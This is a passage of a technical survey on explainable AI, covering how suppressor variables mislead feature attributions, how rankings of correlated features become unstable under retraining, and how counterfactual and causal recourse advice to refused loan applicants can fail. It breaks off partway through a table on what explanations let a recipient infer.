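Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a doctor who tests for diabetes by measuring a patient's blood glucose after breakfast. In their simplified model, the reading is 85, plus 0.4 for every gram of carbohydrate in the breakfast, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise. A reading of 125 therefore suggests diabetes in someone who ate nothing, but it is the average for a healthy person who ate 100 grams of carbohydrate. A good predictive model needs the carbohydrate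 amount as an input, even though one meal is unrelated to whether the patient has diabetes. A large breakfast gets a negative Shapley value, which a reader could take to mean that carbohydrates protect against diabetes.

### Credit for a feature unrelated to the target

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, hold feature attributions to a minimum standard called the statistical association property. A method has the property if a non-zero score for a feature always indicates a statistical association between that feature and the target, the true outcome that the model tries to predict. With $e_j$ for the score of feature $X_j$ and $Y$ for the target,

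$$e_j \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y$$

where the symbol on the right means "is not independent of". The target here is the outcome in the world, such as whether an applicant repays, and the model's prediction of it doesn't count.

Their simplest counterexample has two features and no random error. Let $X_2$ be independent of $Y$, and let $X_1 = Y - X_2$. The best linear model is $f = X_1 + X_2$, which recovers $Y$ perfectly. Suppose that all three quantities average zero and that in one case $Y = 1$ and $X_2 = 3$, so $X_1 = -2$. In a linear model whose coefficients are both 1, the marginal Shapley value of a feature is its distance from its average:

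$$\phi_1 = -2, \qquad \phi_2 = +3$$

The scores correctly add up to the output of 1. But the larger score goes to $X_2$, which carries no information about $Y$, while the informative feature seems to count against the outcome.

The conditional value function does no better. If $Y$ and $X_2$ are normally distributed with variance 1, learning only that $X_1 = -2$ moves the expected output to $-1$, and learning only that $X_2 = 3$ leaves it at 0. The scores are then

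$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[(-1-0)+(1-0)\big] = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[(0-0)+(1-(-1))\big] = 1$$

so the uninformative feature gets all the credit. The same calculation for other methods gives the following results.

| Method | $X_1$ (informative) | $X_2$ (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 1 | 1 |
| LIME, with noise added to each feature | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from a baseline of zeros | −2 | 3 |
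| Marginal Shapley values | −2 | 3 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 0 | 1 |
| Permutation importance, using squared error | 4 | 2 |
| Slope of the partial dependence curve | 1 | 1 |
| Change needed to reach the nearest point with output 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, prove that all these methods can credit a suppressor in a similar two-class problem whose two features have correlated noise. (XAI stands for explainable artificial intelligence.) Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes scores backwards through a neural network, also fails. Looking only at the top-ranked features doesn't help, because the model's weight on the suppressor can be more than twice its weight on the informative feature. Using a readable model doesn't avoid the problem either, since it occurs even in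 the linear model here, whose weights are 1 and 1.

The result for counterfactuals depends on the distance measure. Wilming and colleagues use straight-line distance, which spreads the change over both features. Under the distance that Wachter and colleagues proposed, changes to $X_1$ add less distance because $X_1$ varies more than the suppressor, so the nearest counterfactual would lower $X_1$ from $-2$ to $-3$ and leave the suppressor unchanged.

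A few methods do give the suppressor a score of zero. One, Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which is zero for $X_2$ because the output in the example equals $Y$. Another plots the average output among real rows that share a value of the feature, which gives a flat line for $X_2$. Wilming and colleagues say these methods succeed because they use the correlations in the data. But using the correlations can't be sufficient, since conditional Shapley values also use them and still give $X_2$ a nonzero score.

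### Bias checks and scientific discovery

Suppose $X_2$ is a protected characteristic, and an auditor finds that it has the highest score in the model. The model uses the characteristic only to remove its influence from $X_1$, so its output equals $Y$ and is independent of $X_2$. From the score, the auditor could easily conclude that the model discriminates and order the lender to delete the column. The best remaining prediction would then be $X_1/2$, or $(Y - X_2)/2$, which does depend on the characteristic. Haufe and colleagues therefore argue that a high score for a protected characteristic should be checked further to see whether the model exploits the characteristic or corrects for it.

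A researcher who uses a model to search for genes related to a disease could spend years on a gene that only helps to calibrate the measurement of another. A high score could also mislead a doctor. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model adjusts for age. A doctor who sees a high score for age might wrongly reject the model.

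One reply is that these methods are meant to describe the model, not the world. This is the causal argument for marginal values again, and it is right about the model. If someone changes the $X_2$ field from 0 to 3 and leaves $X_1$ alone, the program's output rises by 3. That is all a developer needs to know to drop columns that the model doesn't use, an application that Haufe and colleagues accept. It would also help an engineer predict what will happen if the data feed for $X_2$ breaks.

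But people often want an explanation to tell them about repayment, disease or job performance, and the reply doesn't help with that. Even the claim that the output depends on $X_2$ holds only for edits to the program's input fields. In the world, a rise of 3 in $X_2$ lowers $X_1$ by 3, and the output stays the same.

The statistical association property can rule out credit that a feature deserves. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent coin flips, each $+1$ or $-1$, and let $Y = X_1 X_2$. Each flip alone is independent of $Y$, so a method with the property would have to give both features zero credit, even though together they determine $Y$. Martin and Haufe use a product of two features to argue that scoring features one at a time is not enough.

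These proofs also don't show how often suppressors matter. Haufe and colleagues say that suppressors are widespread in real data. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), which found the same failures in simulations, is more cautious, saying that their effect on explanations in practice is hard to estimate and probably differs between fields.

### Corrections proposed in 2025 and 2026

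Pattern was designed for linear models. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend it to individual decisions by non-linear models. Their method, PatternLocal, starts from the weights $w$ that LIME, KernelSHAP or a gradient produces near one input. It applies those weights to real training rows in the neighbourhood, which gives each row a simplified output $\tilde y = w \cdot x$, and then scores each feature by how it varies with that output:

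$$a_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, \tilde y)}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde y) + \lambda}$$

The constant $\lambda$ steadies the estimate when few rows are nearby.

In one worked example, the target is the sign of $s_1 s_2$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are independent signals. The model's inputs are $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, where $d$ is noise. It can recover the target from the sign of $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$. At the input $(2, 1, 1)$ the gradient of this product is $(2, 1, -1)$, so the suppressor $x_3$ gets as much weight, in absolute size, as $x_2$. PatternLocal scores the inputs in the proportions $(2, 1, 0)$, giving $x_3$ no credit.

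The score of zero depends on the features varying together near this input as they do in the data as a whole. In a very narrow neighbourhood, they don't, and the scores move back towards the original weights. But a wide neighbourhood may contain inputs that the model treats quite differently. The method also requires training data, which someone with only black-box access may not have.

Martin and Haufe's own correction, cc-Shapley, changes how the formula treats the other features. An ordinary conditional calculation asks how much feature $X_j$ adds once someone has observed the features in $S$. The corrected version supposes that someone has set them by hand:

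$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid X_j,\, do(S)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid do(S)\big]$$

In the breakfast example, a doctor who has observed a high glucose reading learns something about diabetes from hearing about the breakfast. If an experimenter had set the glucose level, it would no longer depend on diabetes or breakfast, and hearing about the breakfast would tell the doctor nothing about diabetes. The breakfast therefore gets a score of zero, although it still helps determine how much credit the glucose reading should get. Martin and Haufe prove that a feature gets zero if the causal diagram has no open path between it and the target, meaning no chain of influences that could carry information between them. The two coin flips keep their credit because both are causes of $Y$.

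The method needs a correct diagram, and for every feature it fits two models for each possible set of other features. With 20 features, that is more than 500,000 sets per feature. The scores also need not add up to the prediction. For $X_1 = Y - X_2$ with the values used above, $X_1$ contributes $-1$ by itself and $+1$ once someone has set $X_2$, so its score averages to 0. The suppressor $X_2$ also gets 0, so the scores sum to 0 although the output is 1. Because the method fits new models to the data, its scores describe the outcome better than they describe the model a lender has deployed.

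Other causal methods do not solve the problem. According to Martin and Haufe, the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues still give the breakfast a negative score. *Causal SHAP* (2025) multiplies each contribution by the feature's share of the total causal effect on the target, so a feature with no causal path to the target gets zero. This removes the breakfast, but it would also remove the glucose reading, since diabetes raises glucose and not the other way round. The doctor would then have no useful feature.

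### Why interchangeable features have no fixed ranking

A suppressor can mislead a reader even if nobody retrains the model. A different problem arises when two correlated features are equally useful and the lender retrains the model. In the loan example, training could produce either the model that uses only the loan size or its twin that uses only the repayment. The result may depend on the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices made during training. The marginal Shapley values give all the credit to the loan size in the first case and to the repayment in the second.

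Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such features can meet three requirements at once. It is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more importance. It is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training could produce. It is complete if it decides every pair, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with the completeness of integrated gradients, which concerns the sum of the scores.)

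The proof's only premise, called the Rashomon property, is that for any two features in a correlated group, some trained model gives the first more importance and another gives the second more.

Suppose a ranking meets all three requirements. Because it is complete, it puts one of the two features first, say the loan. Because it is stable, it also puts the loan first for the model that gives more importance to the repayment. But to be faithful to that model, it would have to put the repayment first, which is a contradiction.

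The proof is simple, so the result depends on whether its premise holds. The premise is easy to satisfy for exactly interchangeable features, because swapping the two inputs of any model gives an equally accurate model with the two scores swapped. If the training procedure also treats the features alike and never gives them equal scores, each order occurs half the time, so any fixed ranking is wrong for half of the models.

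The premise can fail for two strongly correlated features if one is clearly more useful than the other. Caraker and colleagues tested this on 32,581 Lending Club loans. They found three pairs of correlated features, one of which was the borrower's age and length of credit history, but none of the rankings were unstable, because the features in each pair differed in importance.

The theorem also covers conditional Shapley values, provided that these differ between the two features. They don't differ in the loan example, where the loan and the repayment each get $\tfrac14$ under both models. The conditional rule is therefore stable and faithful there, but it produces a tie.

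Audits for discrimination have the same problem. A postcode can stand in for race and may be correlated with income. If postcode and income are about equally important, two auditors who retrain the same model with different seeds will disagree about half the time on which ranks higher. The theorem applies only to this order, however, and not to whether the model uses the postcode at all.

### How boosting favours the first feature it picks

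Gradient boosting, the technique behind XGBoost and similar software, builds a model from many small decision trees, each predicting the errors left by the earlier ones. Suppose two features, A and B, are almost identical, and the first tree splits on A because of a tiny numerical difference. That split removes part of the signal that A and B share, so both become less useful to the next tree. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that what remains slightly favours A and that this advantage builds up over thousands of trees, an effect they call first-mover bias.

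To test this, they simulated groups of five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9. As they added trees to a single model, a growing share of the group's importance went to one feature. They also measured how closely the rankings from repeated runs agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.938 for a single model with about 15,000 trees, 0.958 for an ordinary tuned model, and 0.977 for an average over independently trained models. The growing share is better evidence for their explanation than the agreement scores, because averaging would cancel any arbitrary preference that changes from run to run, whatever caused it.

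*The Attribution Impossibility* turns the mechanism into a formula. Take two features with correlation $\rho$ and a model with $T$ trees. The paper assumes that the feature chosen first accounts for $T/(2-\rho^2)$ splits and the other for $(1-\rho^2)T/(2-\rho^2)$, and that importance is proportional to the number of splits. The ratio of their importances is then

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

With $\rho = 0.9$ and 100 trees, the formula gives the first feature 84 splits and the second 16, a ratio of about 5.3. In the paper's simulations at this correlation, the split counts differed by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth. The second assumption is also rough, because the importance per split varied considerably between models. Caraker and colleagues therefore treat the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction.

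They checked both results in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The impossibility theorem assumes only the Rashomon property. The ratio also depends on modelling axioms about how boosted trees split. Lean confirms that the ratio follows from these axioms, but it can't confirm that XGBoost satisfies them. Checking the proofs also exposed two contradictions in an earlier version of the axioms.

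The ratio is infinite for a lasso that keeps only one feature of a correlated group. A random forest trains its trees independently, so no feature can build up an advantage, and the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows.

### A survey of 77 datasets

Caraker and colleagues measured how common unstable rankings are across 77 public datasets, mostly from a standard machine learning benchmark. They trained 20 XGBoost models on each dataset, changing only the seed, and ranked the features by their average absolute SHAP value on a fixed set of up to 500 rows. They called a pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 unstable if more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature was more important, and they called a dataset unstable if it had at least one such pair.

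By this definition, 52 of the 77 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest. Some of this difference follows from the definition, because a dataset with more features has more pairs and so more chances to include an unstable one. The two features that trade places might be the most important in the model or near the bottom of the ranking, so the 68% figure doesn't mean that 68% of rankings are unreliable.

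Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound, because 20 models are too few to catch every unstable pair. If the true rate of disagreement for a pair is 10%, the survey has only a 32% chance of flagging it, and at 15% the chance is 60%. But the survey can also wrongly flag a pair with a true rate of 5%, which should count as stable, and the chance of this is 7.5%. If a dataset had ten such pairs and they were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 54%. The survey is good evidence that unstable pairs are common in benchmark data, but the true figure could be above or below 68%.

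Rankings are also unstable with models other than boosted trees and methods other than SHAP. With boosted trees on a breast cancer dataset, 41% of the 435 feature pairs were unstable under SHAP and 91% under permutation importance. With neural networks, 87% were unstable under SHAP. These experiments used a different test set for each seed, which adds instability. In a comparison using boosted trees, fixing the test set reduced the share of unstable pairs from 37% to 23%.

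### Averaging over retrained models

Since the three requirements can't all hold, Caraker and colleagues give up completeness. Their remedy is to train $M$ models with independent seeds, average the importance scores and report a tie wherever the difference is too small to trust. For two features, let $\Delta$ be the average difference in importance and $\sigma$ its standard deviation from one model to the next. The features count as tied if

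$$\frac{|\Delta|}{\sigma/\sqrt{M}} < 1.96$$

They recommend averaging about 25 models. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 reduced the rate at which pairs changed order from 18.7% to 3.7%. Retraining with new seeds is enough for this. Their full procedure, DASH, also varies the training settings and selects models that rely on different features, but its rankings were no more stable than those from plain retraining in the main simulations.

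Twenty-five models are not enough for every pair. Keeping the rate of wrong orderings below 5% requires about $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ models. When the difference is half a standard deviation, 11 models are enough. The hardest pair in the breast cancer data, two measures of cell size with a correlation of 0.98, has a difference of only 0.15 standard deviations and needs about 120. With 25 models, its order still changed 29.8% of the time. Caraker and colleagues report no changes with 50 models, but they had trained only 50 in total, so this may reflect averaging the same models each time.

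When features are exactly interchangeable, $\Delta$ is zero, so training more models won't establish an order and a tie is the correct answer. A tie can also mean that the analyst trained too few models to detect a real difference, and the test can't distinguish between these cases.

Averaging takes more computing time. In the simulations, the ordinary workflow of tuning and explaining one model took 44 seconds, compared with 234 seconds for 30 retrained models and 140 seconds for DASH. A bank with a small model can spare that time, but an outside auditor or a refused applicant can't use averaging because they can't retrain the model without the data and the training code.

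The averaged ranking describes what models of this kind tend to rely on, whereas an applicant was refused by one particular model. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated income features and trained 25 models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on which model produced the explanation. Averaging made the main reason stable for all of them, although in 12.3% of cases the result was a tie between income features. The stable reason may still differ from the main reason in the model that refused the applicant.

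## Causal analysis of counterfactual advice

A refused applicant who receives a counterfactual explanation still has to find an action that would produce the changed row.

Suppose a lender scores applicants by adding their income, in thousands of pounds, to four times their years in their current job, and approves anyone who scores at least 60. An applicant with an income of £48,000 and two years in the job scores 48 + 8 = 56. With £4,000 more income and the same two years, the score would be 60, so the lender advises the applicant to earn £4,000 more.

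The applicant finds a new job that pays £52,000. Their time in the job goes back to zero, so the score falls to 52 and the lender refuses again. The applicant would need two years in the new job to reach 60. If they had stayed in the old job for another year and got a raise of £1,500, the score would have been 49.5 + 12 = 61.5. Even without the raise, it would have been 60.

The lender's arithmetic was correct, since someone earning £52,000 with two years in the job scores 60. The advice failed because it assumed the applicant could change income without changing time in the job.

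### From features to actions

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) uses the same two features to make this point. It identifies four assumptions behind such advice. The first is that each change in a feature corresponds to a clear action. "Earn more" could mean changing jobs, asking for a raise or working longer hours, which take different amounts of time and have different effects on time in the job. Six months of hard work to win a raise would be wasted if six more months in the job would have been enough. An applicant who doesn't know that the lender counts years in the job also has no reason to avoid changing jobs. Adding "without changing jobs" to the advice would have prevented the mistake in the example, but the lender would have had to anticipate it.

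Another assumption is that features share a scale, so that a search can compare a change in pounds with a change in years.

The advice also ignores decisions elsewhere in the applicant's life. Someone who needs the better health insurance that comes with a new job may sensibly take the job and give up the loan. A higher income brings benefits well beyond the loan, so it may be worth pursuing even if it is not the nearest counterfactual. To account for this, the lender would need to know about the applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because advice meant to respect people's autonomy would require intruding on their privacy.

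Finally, the advice assumes that the model is stable, monotonic and binary. Lenders regularly retrain their models, so an applicant who spends a year following the advice may then face a different rule. Wachter and colleagues propose that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must keep even if the model has changed. In a monotonic model, going further in the recommended direction never hurts. But a model could favour people with two to four years in a job over people with five or more, so an applicant advised to stay in a job longer could stay too long. Lenders also decide the interest rate, not only whether to approve the loan. A counterfactual that leads to an expensive loan may not help someone who wants a cheap one, and a lender that chooses which outcome the counterfactual leads to could choose the rate that earns it the most.

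### How the distance determines the advice

One more year in the job at the same income would also give a score of 60. The nearest counterfactual is either this or the extra £4,000, depending on how many pounds count as much as a year. Wachter and colleagues measure distance by dividing each change by how much the feature typically varies. If income typically varies by £12,000 and time in the job by two years, the extra income is at a distance of 1/3 and the extra year at 1/2, so the lender recommends earning more.

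Now suppose a second lender uses the same rule, but time in the job varies twice as much among its applicants. The extra year is then a distance of only 1/4, so this lender advises the same applicant to wait. The advice changes only because the other people in the data are different.

| Distance | £4,000 more | One more year | Nearest counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of changes, scaled by £12,000 and 2 years | 0.33 | 0.50 | Earn £4,000 more |
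| Sum of changes, scaled by £12,000 and 4 years | 0.33 | 0.25 | Stay one more year |
| Straight line, scaled by £12,000 and 2 years | 0.33 | 0.50 | Earn £2,770 more and stay nearly four more months (0.28) |
| Number of features changed | 1 | 1 | A tie |

How much applicants differ from one another is a poor guide to how hard it is for one of them to change. Barocas and colleagues argue that the scale should reflect the money, effort or time the applicant would need, but this varies from person to person. A distance scaled this way also favours features that are easy to change, so it can hide the fact that a decision depended mostly on something the applicant cannot change.

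Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, state nine axioms that a method might satisfy and use them to separate five types of counterfactual. Every method that minimises a distance produces the least restrictive type. Such a method always returns an answer (Success), the answer lists only values that differ from the applicant's own (Novelty), and adopting those values while keeping all the others the same changes the decision (Weak Validity).

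A stricter axiom, Strong Validity, requires that the decision change regardless of the other values. An income of £52,000 fails because an applicant with that income and no time in the job scores 52. An income of £60,000 passes because no length of employment can bring the score below 60.

Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can satisfy Success, Novelty and Strong Validity together for every model. For example, suppose a lender approves only people who hold exactly one of two credit cards, A and B. An applicant with neither can gain approval by getting one card, but only if they don't also get the other. So no list of changes guarantees approval unless it also specifies what must stay the same. The proof assumes that every combination of feature values is possible, including ones that no real person could have, so a lender that can rule out some combinations may be able to give stronger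 guarantees.

### Independently manipulable features

The assumption that applicants can change features one at a time has a name in the literature, independently manipulable features. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, draw it as a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. Every feature has an arrow to the decision $\hat Y$, and there are no other arrows:

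$$V_1 \to \hat Y, \quad V_2 \to \hat Y, \quad \dots, \quad V_k \to \hat Y$$

In their example, $V_1$ is income and $V_2$ is spending, both in standardised units. The lender approves anyone whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1. One applicant has an income of 1 and spending of 0.5, a gap of 0.5. According to the diagram above, raising income by 0.5 is enough for approval.

But people who earn more tend to spend more. Suppose the true diagram has an extra arrow from income to spending, and each unit of income adds $\alpha$ units of spending. A raise of $\delta$ then widens the gap by only $(1-\alpha)\delta$, so the applicant needs

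$$0.5 + (1-\alpha)\,\delta \ge 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \delta \ge \frac{1}{2(1-\alpha)} \qquad (\alpha < 1)$$

If the applicant spends half of any extra income ($\alpha = 0.5$), they need a raise of 1, twice the raise originally advised. At $\alpha = 0.8$ they need a raise of 2.5. If $\alpha$ is 1 or more, no raise is enough.

The extra arrow helps only if it is correct. Living in an expensive city could raise both pay and spending, which could produce the same correlation with no arrow between them. A raise would then not change spending, and the original advice of 0.5 would be right. A lender that inferred the arrow from the correlation would tell the applicant to earn more than necessary.

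Causal recourse, which Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues developed, searches over actions instead of rows. For an applicant with features $x$, it looks for the cheapest action $a$ that is likely enough to change the decision:

$$\min_a \; \mathrm{cost}(x, a) \quad \text{such that} \quad P\big(\hat Y_{\text{after}} = 1 \mid x,\, do(a)\big) \ge t$$

In the loan example, it would compare changing jobs with waiting, and would include the effect of each on both features.

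Plečko and colleagues show that this probability can be impossible to determine even with a correct diagram and a known decision rule. Suppose a training course adds one point to people's scores on average, and the pass mark is 1. Someone who hasn't taken the course scores 0.5, half a point above the average for people without it. If the personal qualities behind that half point help just as much after the course, this person will score 1.5 and pass. If those qualities instead lower the score by half a point after the course, the person will score 0.5 again and fail. When scores are spread symmetrically around the average, both possibilities produce identical data. Even a randomised experiment can't distinguish them, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the course.

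Earlier causal methods also assume that an applicant's unobserved circumstances stay the same until the next decision. Plečko and colleagues illustrate the effect of this assumption with an exam. Attending office hours adds one point, and the rest of the score depends on ability, stress and sleep. A student who didn't attend scored 0, and the pass mark is 1. If nothing else changes, attending will raise the score to 1 and the student will pass. If ability stays the same but stress and sleep take new values, the chance of passing is only 50%.

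Their remedy is to collect data on the same people before and after they follow the advice, which shows how much of a person's circumstances carries over. A lender without such records can only try different assumptions and see how much the answer changes. Plečko and colleagues used data on 10,459 applicants for home equity credit but had to simulate what happened after applicants followed the advice.

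### Changing the prediction or changing the outcome

Advice can improve an applicant's prediction without improving the outcome being predicted. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that predicts whether job applicants are good software engineers. Two of its features are a master's degree and activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. A degree increases skill, while GitHub activity results from it. An applicant could improve the prediction by taking the degree or by running a tool that automatically creates daily activity, but the tool would not make them a better engineer.

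Ordinary counterfactuals can recommend either one. So can causal recourse, since a correct diagram would confirm that the tool changes the prediction. Improvement-focused causal recourse, which König and co-authors had proposed earlier, replaces the model's decision in the formula with the true outcome $Y$:

$$\min_a \; \mathrm{cost}(x, a) \quad \text{such that} \quad P\big(Y_{\text{after}} = 1 \mid x,\, do(a)\big) \ge t$$

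This method recommends the degree, because running the tool doesn't make anyone a better engineer. If the model is accurate, someone who has actually improved will probably also get the better decision. But the method requires knowledge of what causes skill or repayment in the world, which is more than the other methods require. Following its advice can also take much more work for the applicant, who may only want the job.

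### When many people follow the advice

If thousands of applicants fake their GitHub activity, it stops being a sign of skill. When the company retrains its model on the new data, the model gives the activity less weight, and applicants who followed the advice may fail again. König and colleagues call advice performatively valid if this doesn't happen. The best possible model for any mixture of the old applicants and those who followed the advice must still accept every set of features that the original model accepted.

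The same could happen to the loan applicant who waited. Suppose long employment predicts repayment mainly because reliable people tend to keep their jobs. If many applicants stay in a job just to qualify for a loan, length of employment predicts repayment less well. If the retrained rule then gave fewer than 3.5 points per year and kept the threshold at 60, an applicant with £49,500 and three years in the job would no longer qualify.

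König and colleagues prove that, if no unmeasured factor influences several of the variables at once, advice can undermine itself in only two ways. One is by recommending a change to an effect of the outcome, such as GitHub activity. In another of their examples, a psychiatric hospital uses a general risk score and a quick mood test to decide whether a patient can spend a day outside. If patients learn which answers to give, the test becomes less informative. The retrained model then relies more on the general score and again refuses patients whose general score is unfavourable.

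The advice can also fail if it recommends changing only a cause, but an effect influenced who received the advice. Suppose that 55% of applicants with a degree are qualified and the company accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance. Among applicants without a degree, GitHub activity identifies exactly who is qualified, so the company rejects those with no activity and advises them to get a degree. They have less of an unobserved quality, which König and colleagues call autonomy, and even with a degree only 18% of them are qualified. If they come to make up a fifth of all applicants with degrees, the qualified share falls to

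$$0.8 \times 0.55 + 0.2 \times 0.18 \approx 0.476$$

The retrained model then rejects everyone with a degree, including people who had one all along.

Advice is certain to remain valid if neither the model nor the search for advice uses any effects of the outcome. Leaving them out may make the model less accurate, since effects are often good predictors. If the model does use them, advice that changes only causes remains valid under either of two conditions. The first is that the unobserved influences on the outcome and its effects vary afresh before the next decision, as a patient's mood might. The second is that these influences stay the same and the features reveal their combined influence equally well before and after the change. Linear models with added noise meet the second condition, but the example with the degree does not, because GitHub activity reveals nothing about people who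 have a degree.

König and colleagues tested the methods in five artificial settings and one based on real data about college grades. After they retrained the models on data in which one third came from people who had followed the advice, the acceptance rate in the college setting fell by nearly 80% for counterfactuals and causal recourse. For improvement-focused recourse, it did not change in any setting. The size of the drop partly reflects the design, because the researchers made the effect easier to change than the cause in every setting, so the other two methods recommended changing the effect. The results show that such advice can fail badly, but the study did not measure how often real lenders give it.

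### Advice based on incomplete records

A lender may also base its advice on incorrect data. Suppose the applicant's time in the job is missing from the file, and the lender fills in 2.5 years. The score then appears to be 58, so the lender advises the applicant to earn £2,000 more. If the true figure is two years, the extra income raises the score only to 58, which is still too low, even if it comes from a raise in the same job.

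In *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs*, Leofante, Neider and Yalçıner (2026) tested ten methods on four datasets, covering wine, diabetes, concrete and a power plant. They deleted one, two or three values per row at random, filled the gaps in three standard ways, and checked whether the recommended change worked on the original row. Nine of the ten methods always found a counterfactual with the desired label, but the change often failed on the original row. With one value missing, the median success rate was 71% for ordinary methods and 86% for robust methods, which aim to find counterfactuals that survive small changes to the model. With three values missing, the rates were 59% and 70%.

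The robust methods required larger changes than the method that only minimises distance. ARMIN, a method designed for missing data, looks for a counterfactual that works for several possible ways of filling in the missing values. It succeeded about as often as the robust methods, but its counterfactuals were the least realistic.

These success rates may be too optimistic for people. Leofante and colleagues added the recommended change to the true row and held everything else fixed, so the test leaves out side effects like the lost years in the job. Values in real files also seldom go missing at random. A lender may be unable to decide on an incomplete application, in which case the question doesn't arise. The problem is clearer for a power plant with a broken sensor, where the operator knows which result is needed.

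### Learned dependencies and safety margins

Since few lenders have a reliable causal diagram, some methods learn the dependencies between features from data. Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa (2026), in *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints*, propose a method called DANCE, which predicts each feature of a candidate $c$ from the features that point to it in a learned diagram. It then penalises the candidate for departing from these predictions:

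$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big(c_i - \sum_{p \to i} w_{p \to i}\, c_p\Big)^2$$

Here $k$ is the number of features and $w_{p \to i}$ is the strength of the arrow from feature $p$ to feature $i$. Experts can add or correct arrows.

On 140 datasets, DANCE ranked best of eight methods for plausibility, as expected, because the plausibility measure was the same penalty that DANCE minimises. Its counterfactuals were less varied than those of two other methods, including Wachter and colleagues', so applicants would have fewer alternatives to choose from.

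Bobek and colleagues use the learned diagram to judge what is plausible, without assuming that its arrows are causal. This approach can rule out a £30,000 loan with a £100 monthly repayment, but it may not help the applicant who changed jobs. An income of £52,000 after two years in a job is plausible, but this applicant cannot reach that combination by changing jobs now.

Robust search addresses a different problem, that people may not hit the target exactly. *Structure-Aware Robust Counterfactual Explanations via Conditional Gaussian Network Classifiers* (Liao, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) looks for the nearest point such that the model accepts both it and every point within a chosen margin around it. The distance measure accounts for correlations, so changing two features in the way they usually vary together counts as a smaller step. The method works only if the lender's model is a network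 of normally distributed features with known dependencies, so it can't explain an existing neural network or random forest. As in DANCE, the network's arrows don't show what would happen if someone intervened.

More dependencies also make the search slower. On a diabetes dataset with eight features, one version took about 2 seconds when the features were independent and 872 seconds with 18 dependencies. A version that solved the original equations directly took less than a tenth of a second in both cases, but timed out in a few runs on a dataset with 32 features.

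A margin protects the loan applicant against small shortfalls. If the lender recommends earning £5,000 more instead of £4,000, a raise of £4,500 in the same job is still enough. But changing jobs lowers the applicant's score by eight points. To cover that loss, the lender would have to recommend earning £12,000 more, three times what an applicant who stays in the same job needs.

Barocas and colleagues suggest that advice could also come from records of what earlier applicants did before a lender approved them. These records would show how changing jobs affects the whole application, without anyone having to predict the effect on each feature. However, they would cover only people who applied again, and an action that worked under an old model might not work under the current one.

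## Proofs about what a recipient can learn from an explanation

A refused applicant usually wants to infer more from a counterfactual than the decision on one changed application, for example that any higher income would also be enough. Whether that inference is safe depends on which models the applicant can already rule out. Günther and colleagues based a definition on this dependence and used it to prove when four kinds of explanation help a recipient predict the model's other decisions.

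### What makes an explanation informative

Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the class of models that the recipient considers possible, such as all decision trees. The actual model is $f$ and the applicant's row is $x_0$. Learning the output leaves only the models that give the same output at $x_0$. Receiving an explanation $E$ leaves only those for which $E$ would also be a correct explanation:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}$$

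$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : E \text{ is correct for } g \text{ at } x_0\}$$

Now draw a random sample $S$ of $n$ other applicants, and write $\mathcal{F}|_S$ for all the lists of outputs that models in $\mathcal{F}$ can give them. The explanation is informative if, for large enough $n$,

$$\Pr_S\big(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\big) > 0$$

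In words, there must be some chance of drawing a group of applicants for whom the explanation rules out a list of outputs that was possible given only the output at $x_0$.

An explanation can rule out some models and still be uninformative. A decision tree's score is flat except where it jumps, so its gradient is almost always zero. A zero gradient at an income of £40,000 rules out every tree that splits at exactly £40,000. But moving such a split by a penny gives a tree that is consistent with the explanation and has the same outputs for everyone in the sample, so the recipient has learned nothing about anybody's decision. An explanation also adds nothing if the recipient already knows what it will be, as when every model in the class has the same gradient.

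The theorems cover tabular data. In the table below, an anchor consists of a rule that the applicant meets, such as "income over £30,000 and loan under £10,000", and the share of people meeting that rule who get the same decision as the applicant.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the recipient knows |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function or any polynomial | Limits on the gradient and on how fast it changes |
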